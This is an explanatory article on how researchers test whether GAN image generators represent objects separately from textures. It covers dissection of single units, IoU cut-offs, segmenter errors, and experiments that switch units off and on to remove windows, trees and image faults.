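# What GAN generators learn about scene structure, and how researchers have tested whether they compose objects and textures

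## What a GAN generator is and what "composing a scene" would mean

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that makes new images resembling a collection of existing ones. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. Within a few years, a generator trained only on photographs of kitchens could draw new kitchens with stoves and cabinets in sensible places, although nobody had labeled these objects in the photographs. Researchers have since tried to find out how the network does this. The generator might have separate internal variables for a room's layout, its objects and their surfaces, and combine them. Or it might produce patches of pixels that usually occur together, with nothing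 inside it that corresponds to a stove.

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have overtaken GANs in image generation. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), GANs remain useful where speed and fine control matter more than following a written prompt. The gap in image quality is now small. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports a Fréchet inception distance (a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) of 1.56 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for a GAN that generates each image in one pass. The best many-step diffusion model in the paper's comparison scored 1.13.

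### Training without object labels

Yazdani, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Depth*, give the original training objective as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real photograph, z is the random vector, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the whole expression and the generator to decrease it. The second term falls when the discriminator classifies generated images as real. Because both networks are differentiable, training can calculate which direction to change each pixel to raise the discriminator's estimate, then pass this gradient back through the generator to update its weights.

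The generator never receives a photograph as input, and no term in the objective refers to objects, depth or materials. If a trained generator has variables for such things, they arose because they helped it make images that the discriminator could not distinguish from photographs. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that is discarded after training.

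### One picture, layer by layer

The first detailed studies of generator internals examined Progressive GAN, the system in that 2017 paper. The version that generates 256×256-pixel scenes has 15 convolutional layers, according to *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020).

| Layers | Grid | Units in each layer | Patch of the final picture that lines up with one cell |
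|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 pixels |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1 pixel |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1 pixel |

The generator makes an image of a kitchen from a latent code z, which is a list of 512 random numbers. The first layer turns z into a 4×4 grid with 512 values in each cell, and each of these 8,192 values depends on all 512 numbers in z.

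From the second layer on, the network uses ordinary convolution. Each unit (one channel of a layer) has one filter, three cells wide, three cells high and as deep as the layer below. In the early layers, the filter has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. The network slides the filter over the grid and records one number at each position. The resulting grid of numbers is the unit's feature map for that picture. The weights are the same at every position, so a unit that contributes to table legs can do so anywhere in the room. The network then shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size and rescales the values at each position to a fixed overall magnitude, so a very strong unit weakens the others at the same spot.

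After every second layer, the grid doubles in width and height. Each value becomes a 2×2 block of copies, and the next filters make those copies differ. One cell of layer 4 corresponds to 32×32 pixels, big enough for a small window, but it also affects pixels outside that patch because later filters use neighbouring cells. By layer 14 there are 32 values for every pixel, and the last layer combines them into a colour.

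The name "progressive" refers to training, which starts with 4×4 images and adds finer layers one block at a time. Each new block is faded in gradually while the older layers keep training. In the face network that Karras and colleagues document most fully, the discriminator processes 800,000 real images before the first new block is added. They argue that this order lets the network learn large-scale structure first and detail later.

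A generator can go from coarse grids to fine ones without settling the layout first and the texture later, so whether early layers hold the layout and late layers the texture needs to be tested. In a 2026 study, Hyun and colleagues examined a transformer GAN trained to produce a realistic image at each of several resolutions, and measured how far the intermediate images were from the final one. The distance was often more than 0.8 of the magnitude of the final image, and later stages largely rewrote what earlier ones had produced. Progressive GAN works differently, so this number does not carry over to it.

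### StyleGAN and BigGAN

In Progressive GAN the latent code enters once, at the bottom. Two designs from 2018 deliver it to layers all the way up.

The generator of Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, is known as StyleGAN. It first passes z through a separate eight-layer network, which produces a second vector of 512 numbers called w. The picture itself starts from a 4×4 grid of learned values that is identical for every picture. What varies comes in afterwards, through an operation that follows each convolution. Writing r<sub>i</sub> for the feature map of unit i, the operation is

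$$r_i \;\rightarrow\; s_i \, \frac{r_i - \mu(r_i)}{\sigma(r_i)} + b_i$$

The network subtracts the map's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale s and a shift b, together called a "style", which it computes from w. Because the same scale and shift apply to the whole map, a style can strengthen a unit throughout the picture but cannot by itself strengthen it on the left and weaken it on the right. The normalisation also erases the strengths set by the previous style, so each style affects only one convolution. Experimenters can therefore give coarse and fine layers codes from different pictures. Fresh random noise at every layer adds incidental detail, such as where individual hairs fall.

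*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which splits z into chunks, one for each resolution. It joins each chunk to a vector for the image's class, and the combination sets the scales and shifts of the feature maps at that resolution. A deeper variant uses all of z at each resolution. BigGAN generates 512×512 images without progressive growing, but it needs a class label for every training image. Because the labels already separate dogs from everything else, finding a variable for "dog" inside BigGAN would be less of a discovery than finding one for "oven" inside a kitchen generator.

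### The photographs, the segmenter and a measure of overlap

Most of the scene photographs come from LSUN, a dataset that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built from web searches. It has about ten million labelled pictures in ten scene categories, including kitchens, bedrooms and church exteriors. They combined category names with 696 adjectives such as "messy" and "sunny" to widen the search. Paid online workers answered questions like "Is this a kitchen?" for samples of the results, and classifiers trained on those answers sorted most of the rest. In checks on eleven of the dataset's object categories, about 90% of the labels were right.

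Each label applies to a whole photograph, with no outlines of individual objects such as ovens. Karras and colleagues trained a separate generator for each category, in most cases on 100,000 photographs, so the kitchen generator does not receive the word "kitchen" as an input.

To measure the objects in thousands of generated pictures, researchers need object labels, which they get from a segmenter, a separate network that assigns a label to each pixel. The best-known studies of scene generators used the segmenter from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Its makers trained it on 51,617 images from several collections, many with hand-drawn outlines, and kept another 5,478 for testing. It labels each pixel with an object (from 335 classes), a part of an object and a material. The pixels labeled "table" make up the picture's table mask.

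The usual measure of how closely two masks match is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose one mask has 20 pixels, the other has 30, and 10 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 pixels, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks.

A low IoU means little unless we know how large the masks are. A mask that lies entirely inside a table still scores only 0.2 if it covers a fifth of the table. Unrelated masks can also score above zero. If two masks each cover a random tenth of the picture, they share about 1% of it and together cover about 19%, which gives an IoU of about 0.05.

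Researchers also use IoU to grade the segmenter, by comparing its masks with those that people drew. On held-out photographs, Xiao and colleagues found that the segmenter gave 77% of pixels the correct object class, but its mean IoU was only 23% across object classes and 54% across materials. The mean for objects is low because it counts a rare class as heavily as "wall", and the segmenter is poor at rare classes. Its errors affect every later statement of the form "this unit matches lamps".

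The segmenter makes more mistakes on generated pictures because it was trained on real ones. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined an older, weaker bedroom generator and found units that appeared to match sky, ground and buildings, because distorted images had confused the segmenter. Those labels disappeared once the team left out the units associated with the least realistic pictures.

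### The information is there, but in what form?

In Progressive GAN, the layers up to some middle layer compute r = h(z), where r is all of that layer's feature maps together, and the remaining layers compute the picture x = f(r). *GAN Dissection*, by Bau and colleagues, starts from the observation that r must contain the information about every object visible in the picture, because the remaining layers draw it from r alone. By the same argument, z must contain that information too. Finding that a layer "contains information about tables" is therefore expected, and the open question is what form the information takes.

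It also follows from this argument that one can always recover the table mask from r by running the rest of the generator and then running the segmenter on the resulting image. A decoder is therefore informative only if it is much simpler than that procedure. In StyleGAN and BigGAN, later layers also receive parts of the latent code directly, and StyleGAN's receive noise as well, so a middle layer alone need not contain everything needed to produce the image. For these models, the guarantee covers r together with the inputs to later layers.

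To describe what composing a scene would require, Bau and colleagues divide the values in r into those of a chosen set of units at chosen positions and all the others. If the table at those positions depends mainly on the chosen values and hardly at all on the others, the layer represents the table explicitly. Composition in a fuller sense also requires the later layers to fit such parts together, so that a door can appear on a building but not on a tree.

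A GAN generator could produce a table in a room in three ways. It may work in pixel patterns and have no variables for objects. Its units would then represent edges, colours and wood grain, and a table would appear when these occur in a familiar arrangement. Alternatively, the generator may have usable information about the table well before it produces pixels, but spread over hundreds of units that also help produce the chairs, the floor and the light. Or it may have separable variables, so that changing one changes the table without changing the rest of the room.

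A separable variable can be a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, as well as a single unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accepts that either can carry one meaning. This makes the second and third answers harder to distinguish, because a code for tables that looks scattered when units are examined one at a time may be a single direction.

| | Pixel patterns only | Object information, spread out | Separable object variables |
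|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation** (compare feature maps with object masks) | Maps follow colours, edges and materials, and a match with tables fails when the tables look different | Single maps match several kinds of object weakly | Some unit or direction matches one kind of object across many appearances |
| **Intervention** (force values off or on) | The area smears or changes colour, whatever it shows | Several objects change together, or the object survives because other units also carry it | The object disappears or appears, and the surroundings stay intact |
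| **Decoding** (train a probe, a small model that predicts the object from r) | A simple probe does badly and only a large network succeeds | A simple probe can succeed but needs many units | A simple probe succeeds with a few units or one direction |
| **Inspection of outputs** | Convincing surfaces, with mistakes in number, alignment and perspective | Coherent scenes | Coherent scenes, including combinations that are rare in the photographs |

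The four tests differ in strength. Inspection can provide evidence against the first answer, but it can hardly distinguish the second from the third, and a generator that had memorised its photographs would also pass. Decoding shows that information is easy to extract, but not that the later layers extract it the same way. Intervention comes closest to testing the claim about composition. However, forcing units to chosen values can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so an object might vanish only because the intervention corrupted the image.

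Correlation between a unit's activity and an object is the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to misread. In a network that classifies photographs, a unit responds to lampshades because a lampshade is in the input. In a generator, as Bau and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper, the unit takes its value before any image exists, so it cannot be detecting anything. It may help draw the lampshade, but correlation alone can't show this, because the unit and the lampshade both depend on the same z. A unit that draws bedside tables, for example, would also tend to be active near lampshades without causing them.

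## Matching single channels to objects

Network dissection tests whether single units in a network match kinds of object. To check whether a unit in a kitchen generator follows ovens, for example, a researcher lays the unit's feature map over the finished picture and measures how well the strongly active area overlaps the oven. The method repeats this measurement for every unit in a layer and for hundreds of kinds of object. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017) for networks that classify photographs, and scored the units against images that people had outlined and labelled by hand. Newly generated pictures have no such outlines, so when Bau and colleagues applied the method to generators in 2018, they used the segmenter of Xiao and colleagues to outline the objects.

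### How dissection labels a unit

To test whether a unit in layer 4 of a living-room generator matches the concept "sofa", a researcher generates a picture and keeps the unit's feature map, which at this layer is an 8×8 grid of numbers. The researcher enlarges the grid to the picture's 256×256 pixels by interpolation, which creates smooth transitions between the original cells, and marks every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a chosen threshold. The segmenter marks every pixel it classifies as sofa, and IoU measures how much the two masks overlap.

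One picture would prove little, so Bau and colleagues measured the areas over a sample of 1,000 pictures:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here u is the unit, c is the concept, r<sub>u</sub><sup>↑</sup> is the enlarged feature map, t is the threshold and s<sub>c</sub>(x) is the segmenter's mask for c in the generated picture x. The sign ∧ marks pixels in both masks, and ∨ marks pixels in at least one. The bars stand for area, and 𝔼<sub>z</sub> is the average over random latent codes. Because the formula averages the areas before dividing, strong activity in a picture without a sofa increases the denominator and lowers the score.

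The researcher repeats the calculation for every concept on a list and names the unit after the concept with the highest score. A match counts only if it passes a cut-off. In 2018 Bau and colleagues required an IoU above 0.05 and agreement between the two masks on more than 75% of pixels. In 2020 they required an IoU above 0.04.

The two papers also set the threshold t differently, which matters more than it may seem. The 2018 paper chooses a separate threshold for each pairing of a unit with a concept:

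$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t\,;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t\,,\; s_c(x))}$$

Each pixel has two yes-or-no properties: whether it is in the unit's mask and whether it is in the segmenter's. H, the joint entropy, is the total uncertainty about the pair, and I, the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty the two properties share. The information quality ratio, I/H, is 1 when the masks are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose sofas cover a tenth of all pixels. A threshold that marks exactly those pixels gives a ratio of 1, while a stricter one that marks only a tenth of the sofa area, and nothing else, gives about 0.07. The rule therefore tends to make the unit's mask about as large as the object, if the unit follows the object at all. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of pictures to avoid tuning them to the pictures used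 for scoring.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a single threshold for all concepts, set so that the unit's mask covers the top 1% of positions across all pictures. In layer 5, where the grid has 256 cells, this averages about two and a half cells per picture, though some pictures will have none and others many. This rule is simpler and leaves nothing to tune, but it fixes the mask's average size regardless of the size of the object. Under both rules, dissection records only whether a value is above the threshold, although the later layers receive the value itself.

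### Units for tables, sofas and ovens

Unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues found no obvious feature they shared except being tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, unit 37 matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 units in the dining-room layer match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 in the living-room layer match sofas.

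A unit that responded only to pixel patterns would probably match brown wood or a certain kind of edge, and miss tables that were white or round. The variety of tables the unit matches is evidence against this. Position is harder to rule out, because dining tables tend to stand in the lower middle of a photograph. A unit that was active there in every picture would overlap with many tables, whatever their colour. Scoring each feature map against the table masks of *other* pictures would show how much of the 0.34 comes from position alone.

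The matches depend on the type of scene, as expected if the units reflect the training photographs. Bau and colleagues found units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools in a generator trained on kitchens, and separate units for a person's head and body in one trained on conference rooms. In a generator trained on churches, they matched unit 365 of layer 4 to trees, unit 43 to domes, unit 14 to grass and unit 276 to towers.

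The matches also depend on the layer. In the living-room generator, almost no unit in layer 1 matches an object, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 match objects and parts of objects, with the greatest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, the units mostly match materials, edges and colours. Bau and colleagues found the same rise and fall in the kitchen generator, with a peak at layer 5. In the image classifier they also examined, units in the last convolutional layer matched the most object classes. A peak in the middle makes sense for a generator because its last layers have to produce pixels, whereas a classifier's last layers have to name the scene.

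Some of this pattern would appear even if the network handled objects in the same way throughout. Layers 1 and 2 have a 4×4 grid, and a map of sixteen cells cannot follow the outline of anything smaller than a wall or a large sofa. The late layers have fewer chances to match anything because they have far fewer units, with 64 in layer 12 and 32 in layer 14, against 512 in layer 5. But the late maps are also much finer, so if their units followed whole objects, this would be easier to detect by dissection than in layer 5. The scarcity of object matches near the output is therefore more convincing than the scarcity in the first layers.

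The 2020 paper reports 19 object-specific units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in layer 5 of the kitchen generator. These are probably counts of distinct concepts, some of which are matched by several units. A similar chart for a kitchen generator in Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives totals of 14 objects, 33 parts, one material and six colours. Those totals equal the number of different names on the chart, and the height of each bar shows how many units have that name.

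Most of the "parts" here are halves of objects. The segmenter has only a modest list of real parts, so Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box enclosing each object. With 335 object classes, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on the 2020 list. They also account for 32 of the 33 matched parts in the thesis chart, such as the left half of a window or the bottom half of a refrigerator. A unit that matches "part of a stove" may therefore follow one half of the stove rather than a burner or a door.

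The number of matches depends on how the network is trained. In 2018 Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. The second version gives the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differ, which discourages the generator from producing near-copies of a few scenes. Its units matched over 40% more distinct objects, parts and materials than those in the first version. The third version also rescales the values at each position, and it had 19% more units that matched a concept. As a bedroom generator was trained, the number of matching units, the number of object classes they matched and the average IoU all rose.

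### What people called the same units

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement for the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each unit, five to nine online workers looked at the pictures in which it was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words, giving 3,728 descriptions in total.

| Step | Units |
|---|---|
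| Units in the layer | 512 |
| At least half of the descriptions use the same word | 201 |
| Of these, dissection also gives a label (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| The label is the same word that people used | 104 |
| Most people in a second group rate the label as accurate | 149 |

Most of the 50 labels that differed from the human word were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". So when people agreed about a unit and dissection labeled it, the label was acceptable in 149 of 154 cases, or about 97%. But the check covers only the 201 units that people could name, so it doesn't test any labels that dissection may have given to the other 311. As *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out, raters who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly also cannot catch a label that is too general.

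In one of the five cases where people rejected the label, the workers saw a sofa unit because sofas filled most of the highlighted patches in the 20 pictures where it was most active. Dissection, which used 1,000 pictures, labelled it "ceiling" because ceilings were the more common match in that larger sample. The unit is apparently active on both, most strongly on sofas and more often on ceilings, so it would be odd to call the label simply an error. Dissection cannot record both because it gives each unit only one name.

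The other 47 units that people could name got no confident label from dissection. One of them is active on the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. Its pattern is perfectly regular, but the segmenter has no class for these bars. Bau and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from the list, however clear that concept is to a person. The number of matching units therefore depends partly on which concepts the list includes.

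One remedy is to replace the list with free descriptions. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), online workers described units in seven networks, including 8,736 units from two BigGAN generators. Three people described each unit after looking at the 15 images in which it was most active. Their wording agreed only loosely, with an average score of 0.26 for the BigGAN trained on ImageNet and 0.24 for the one trained on scenes, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. Agreement was similarly low for units in image classifiers, at 0.17 to 0.27. Descriptions that differ in wording can still agree in meaning, as with "antique cars" and "carriages and old cars".

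The descriptions can also be used to check the layer pattern without a segmenter. In the BigGAN trained on scenes, adjectives rise from 5% of the words people used for the layer farthest from the image to 13.5% for the layer nearest it, while nouns fall from 53% to 47%. In the ImageNet version, adjectives rise from 8% to 23%, but the share of nouns hardly changes. People used more words for qualities such as colour near the output, which fits what dissection found in Progressive GAN.

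### What an IoU of 0.05 is worth

If two masks have the same area, an IoU of 0.05 means that they share less than a tenth of it, and the table unit's 0.34 means that they share about half. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises dissection of image classifiers for accepting such low overlap. It calls the cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best examples reach only about 0.30, while most units in the best-scoring network fall short of the cut-off. The cut-off has stayed in use, for example in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which also deals with classifiers.

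The criticism is fair when the unit's mask and the object are similar in size, but the top-1% rule does not produce such masks. If an object fills 10% of all pixels and the unit's mask covers 1%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel lies on the object. The table below shows how much of the mask must fall on the object for the IoU to reach 0.04.

| Share of all pixels that the object fills | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's mask that must lie on the object | Share expected by chance |
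|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 42% | 10% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 100% | 25% |

The same cut-off is therefore lenient for lamps and very strict for cabinets. No unit can match an object that fills more than a quarter of the pixels, which may exclude walls entirely. The rule also favours halves of objects over whole objects. If cabinets fill a fifth of all pixels, a unit can score at most 0.05 for "cabinet" but up to 0.10 for "top half of cabinet". This could be one reason why the kitchen generator has more matches for parts than for whole objects. It is hardly the only one, because the same rule and list gave 51 object classes and only 22 parts in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

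The 2018 rule lets the mask grow to fit the object, so a unit can score high on a large object and a low score is harder to excuse. The cut-off is also easier to pass by chance. A unit whose mask covers a random tenth of the pixels scores just over 0.05 against an unrelated object of the same size. The two masks agree on 82% of the pixels, mostly those that neither covers, so the unit would pass both of the 2018 tests. Chance overlap of this kind doesn't explain the score of unit 65, which is more than six times as high, but it makes the total number of matching units less certain than the best examples suggest.

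*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) also raises concerns about small positive scores and proposes a significance test instead. The test checks whether the difference in a unit's values between images with a concept and images without it is larger than chance would explain. This is an improvement, but dissection tries many labels on each unit. With the 1,825 concepts of the 2020 paper and the usual 5% level, a unit unrelated to all of them would still be expected to pass the test for about 90 of them, unless the researcher corrected for the number of attempts.

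Bau and colleagues (2017) report that, for classifiers, changing the cut-off changes how many units count as matches but leaves the relative order of the networks stable. If this also holds for generators, a comparison such as "layer 5 has more object matches than layer 12" is safer than any single count.

### Errors of the segmenter

Every score so far is calculated as if the segmenter's masks were correct, but Bau and colleagues report that the segmenter's mean IoU with human outlines is only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

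Many of these errors make units look worse than they are. Suppose a unit's mask matched every real table exactly, but the segmenter's table masks had an IoU of 0.5 with the real tables. The unit would score only 0.5 because of the segmenter's errors. A low score can come from a poor unit or a poor segmentation mask, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Systematic errors do more harm because they can create false matches. In the older bedroom generator, a type of GAN called WGAN-GP, some units were matched to sky and buildings. Bau and colleagues compared the images in which each of its units was most active with real photographs, and dropped units whose Fréchet inception distance was 55 or higher. The false labels stood out because nobody expects sky inside a bedroom. If the segmenter mistook a smeared chest of drawers for a bed, the label would look plausible and the error would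 be easy to miss.

The segmenter complicates comparisons between training methods because it works better on realistic pictures, which better generators produce. The number of matching units could therefore rise during training even if the units changed little. Bau and colleagues interpret the rise as the generator gradually learning what a bedroom consists of. That may well be right, but the counts alone don't rule out that part of the rise comes from more accurate segmentation.

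The choice of segmenter affects how well units appear to match concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) labels units with combinations of concepts, using segmenters that accept any word instead of a fixed list. For one group of activations, the average IoU was 0.19 with one such segmenter and 0.28 with another. That gap is roughly twice the cut-offs used to decide whether a unit matches anything.

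### Windows without the window unit

Dissection finds units that match an object, but even a unit that matches well can be a limited predictor of whether the object appears in a picture. Bau and colleagues tested this with unit 314 in layer 5 of the kitchen generator, a unit that matches parts of windows. They took 800 generated kitchens in which windows fill more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they do not. A simple threshold on the unit's highest value in each picture classified 78.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

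That is a strong relation for one unit out of 512 in a network that was never given the word "window". Unit 314 still misclassifies about 350 of the 1,600 pictures, including kitchens with large, clear windows in which it is not active. Something else in the layer must supply the information for those windows. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can produce them, which would fit the 31 table units and the 65 sofa units. Those counts suggest that each object has a group of units rather than a single one, perhaps divided by position, style or part. The shared label "sofa" doesn't show how the 65 units differ, including which ones the later layers use to draw a sofa and which they use only for the shadow underneath or the rug in front.

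## Switching channels off and on

The most direct way to test whether a unit helps draw an object is to change the unit's values and run the rest of the generator. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tried this with windows in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, three years before Bau and colleagues dissected a generator. Their network, DCGAN, turns 100 random numbers into a 64×64-pixel picture, and they trained it on just over three million bedroom images from the LSUN dataset.

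Radford and colleagues first looked for the feature maps associated with windows. In a sample of 150 generated bedrooms, they drew 52 boxes around windows by hand. They then fitted a logistic regression to the values of the second-highest convolutional layer, labeling those inside the boxes "window" and a random sample from the same pictures "not window". The regression gives each feature map a weight, and the weighted sum estimates how likely a position is to lie on a window. They set all 200 feature maps with positive weights to zero at every position and generated new bedrooms with and without the change.

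The network mostly stopped drawing windows. Some disappeared, and others became doors or mirrors. The pictures looked worse, but the rooms kept roughly the same composition, and Radford and colleagues concluded that the generator had separated the scene from its objects well.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The doors and mirrors that replaced some windows resemble them, so the remaining maps apparently still produced something upright and rectangular on that stretch of wall. The generator may have one variable for whether an object goes there and another for whether it is a window. Or the 200 maps may supply bright glass and the rest supply frames, which would be closer to assembling pixel patterns. Radford and colleagues did not count the windows before and after, or report what happens when 200 other maps are set to zero. Picture quality also fell, so some windows may have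 disappeared only because the picture was damaged.

### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

In 2018 Bau and colleagues developed this kind of test into a general method, with a segmenter in place of hand-drawn boxes. They choose a set of units U in one layer and a set of positions P on its grid. To ablate the units, they force their values at P to zero. To insert them, they force the values to a high constant k. Every other value in the layer, written r<sub>rest</sub>, stays as the latent code determined it, and the later layers f draw the picture as usual:

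$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}) \qquad\qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

Each unit has its own constant k. For doors, k is the unit's average value at positions where generated pictures contain a door, with more weight on positions that the door covers more fully.

By their definition, the units in U cause an object if it appears in x<sub>i</sub> and disappears from x<sub>a</sub>. The average causal effect puts a number on this:

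$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\,[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here s<sub>c</sub> marks the pixels at P that the segmenter labels as c, and the average is over random latent codes and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by the object's usual share of the pixels so they can compare rare objects with common ones.

Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the tested pixels, but 30% when the units are on and 4% when they are off. The difference is 26 percentage points, and dividing it by the normal 10% gives an effect of 2.6. A set of units that raises the share to 35% but lowers it only to 9% has the same effect, although switching it off removes hardly any trees. The results of switching units on and off are therefore worth reporting separately, as Bau and colleagues mostly do.

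The measure also reflects only the change in c, so if switching off some units erased both the trees and the church behind them, those units would still score well for trees. Changing a separable variable for trees must leave the church unchanged, and the evidence that it does comes mainly from looking at the pictures.

### Choosing 20 units out of 512

Objects usually depend on more than one unit, so the researcher needs to find a good set. There are more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a dial for each unit. The dial α<sub>u</sub> runs from 0 (leave the unit alone) to 1 (force it completely), and at the chosen positions the values become

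$$r_a' = (1-\alpha)\odot r \qquad\qquad r_i' = \alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r$$

where ⊙ multiplies each unit's values by that unit's own number. If a unit has the value 2 at some position, k is 5 and its dial is at 0.3, partial ablation gives 1.4 and partial insertion gives 2.9.

Because the picture now changes smoothly with the dials, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together. It looks for

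$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\,\big(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\big)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large dial settings, with weight λ. Each dial starts in proportion to its unit's IoU with the object, scaled so that the best-matching unit's dial is 1. After every step, the procedure resets any dial below 0 to 0 and any dial above 1 to 1.

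The penalty makes the dials smaller but does not usually turn them to exactly zero. Bau and colleagues therefore keep the 20 largest and set the others to zero. They use 20 for every object and generator to make comparisons fair, so 20 is not an estimate of how many units an object needs.

The choice of training positions matters for the door experiment below because most positions in the sky, grass and trees of a church picture will not produce a door, so testing them would add little to the training. Bau and colleagues therefore choose half of the training positions from those that already contain the object. The other half lack it but would contain it if all 512 units at that position took their k values. To evaluate the finished set of units, they ablate it across the whole picture and insert it at positions drawn evenly from the grid.

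In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues dropped the optimisation and took the layer's 20 units with the highest IoU for the object. To insert the object, they set each unit to the threshold it exceeds at only 1% of positions.

### Trees, people and windows

In the generator trained on churches, ablating the 20 units of layer 4 that best match trees, about 4% of the layer, removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 random pictures. Bau and colleagues report that the buildings did not change and that the pictures looked about as realistic as before. Ablating more tree units made the trees fewer and smaller.

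This result is easier to explain if layer 4 has separable variables for objects such as trees. If the layer had only general-purpose greens and edges, zeroing 4% of its units would probably have affected grass and shadows about as much as trees. The fit is imperfect, though, because almost half of the tree pixels remain.

How well ablation works depends on the object. In a generator trained on conference rooms, Bau and colleagues ablated five sets of 20 units, one for each kind of object, and measured the effect over 1,000 random pictures. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared entirely. The type of scene also matters, since windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but harder to remove from the other four types of scene they tried. In some of those, windows shrank, became fewer or were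 replaced by something similar, such as a painting. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how much the generator has learned to vary whether an object appears. If nearly every training photograph contains the object, the generator needs no variable to control its presence. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, for example, and modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

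Bau and colleagues propose that windows are part of how the generator represents a bedroom. This is plausible, but they ablated a fixed number of 20 units, and an object that appears in every scene, in many styles and positions, may simply have more units than that. Dissection found 65 sofa units in one layer of a living-room generator, and removing 20 of them would leave most in place. Radford and colleagues removed most windows from a bedroom generator's images by zeroing 200 feature maps, though in a different network and layer. To separate the two explanations, one could keep ablating units until the windows are gone. If ablating 60 units removes the windows and leaves the rest of the bedroom intact, the generator has a separate variable for windows that spans many units. If the rest of the room degrades before the windows disappear, the generator does not represent them separately from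 the bedroom, as Bau and colleagues propose.

### Units that draw faults

Some generated pictures contain recurring faults, such as stains or patches of implausible texture. Bau and colleagues looked for units that might be causing them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they viewed the ten pictures out of 1,000 in which the unit was most active, and flagged the unit if those pictures had noticeable faults. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes.

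They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these fault units were highly active, ablated the units, and compared the results with 50,000 real photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units instead left it at 43.17. Online workers also compared 1,000 pictures per method with the originals, giving 20,000 judgements. The workers judged the altered picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of cases when the fault units were ablated, and in 49.9% when random units were ablated.

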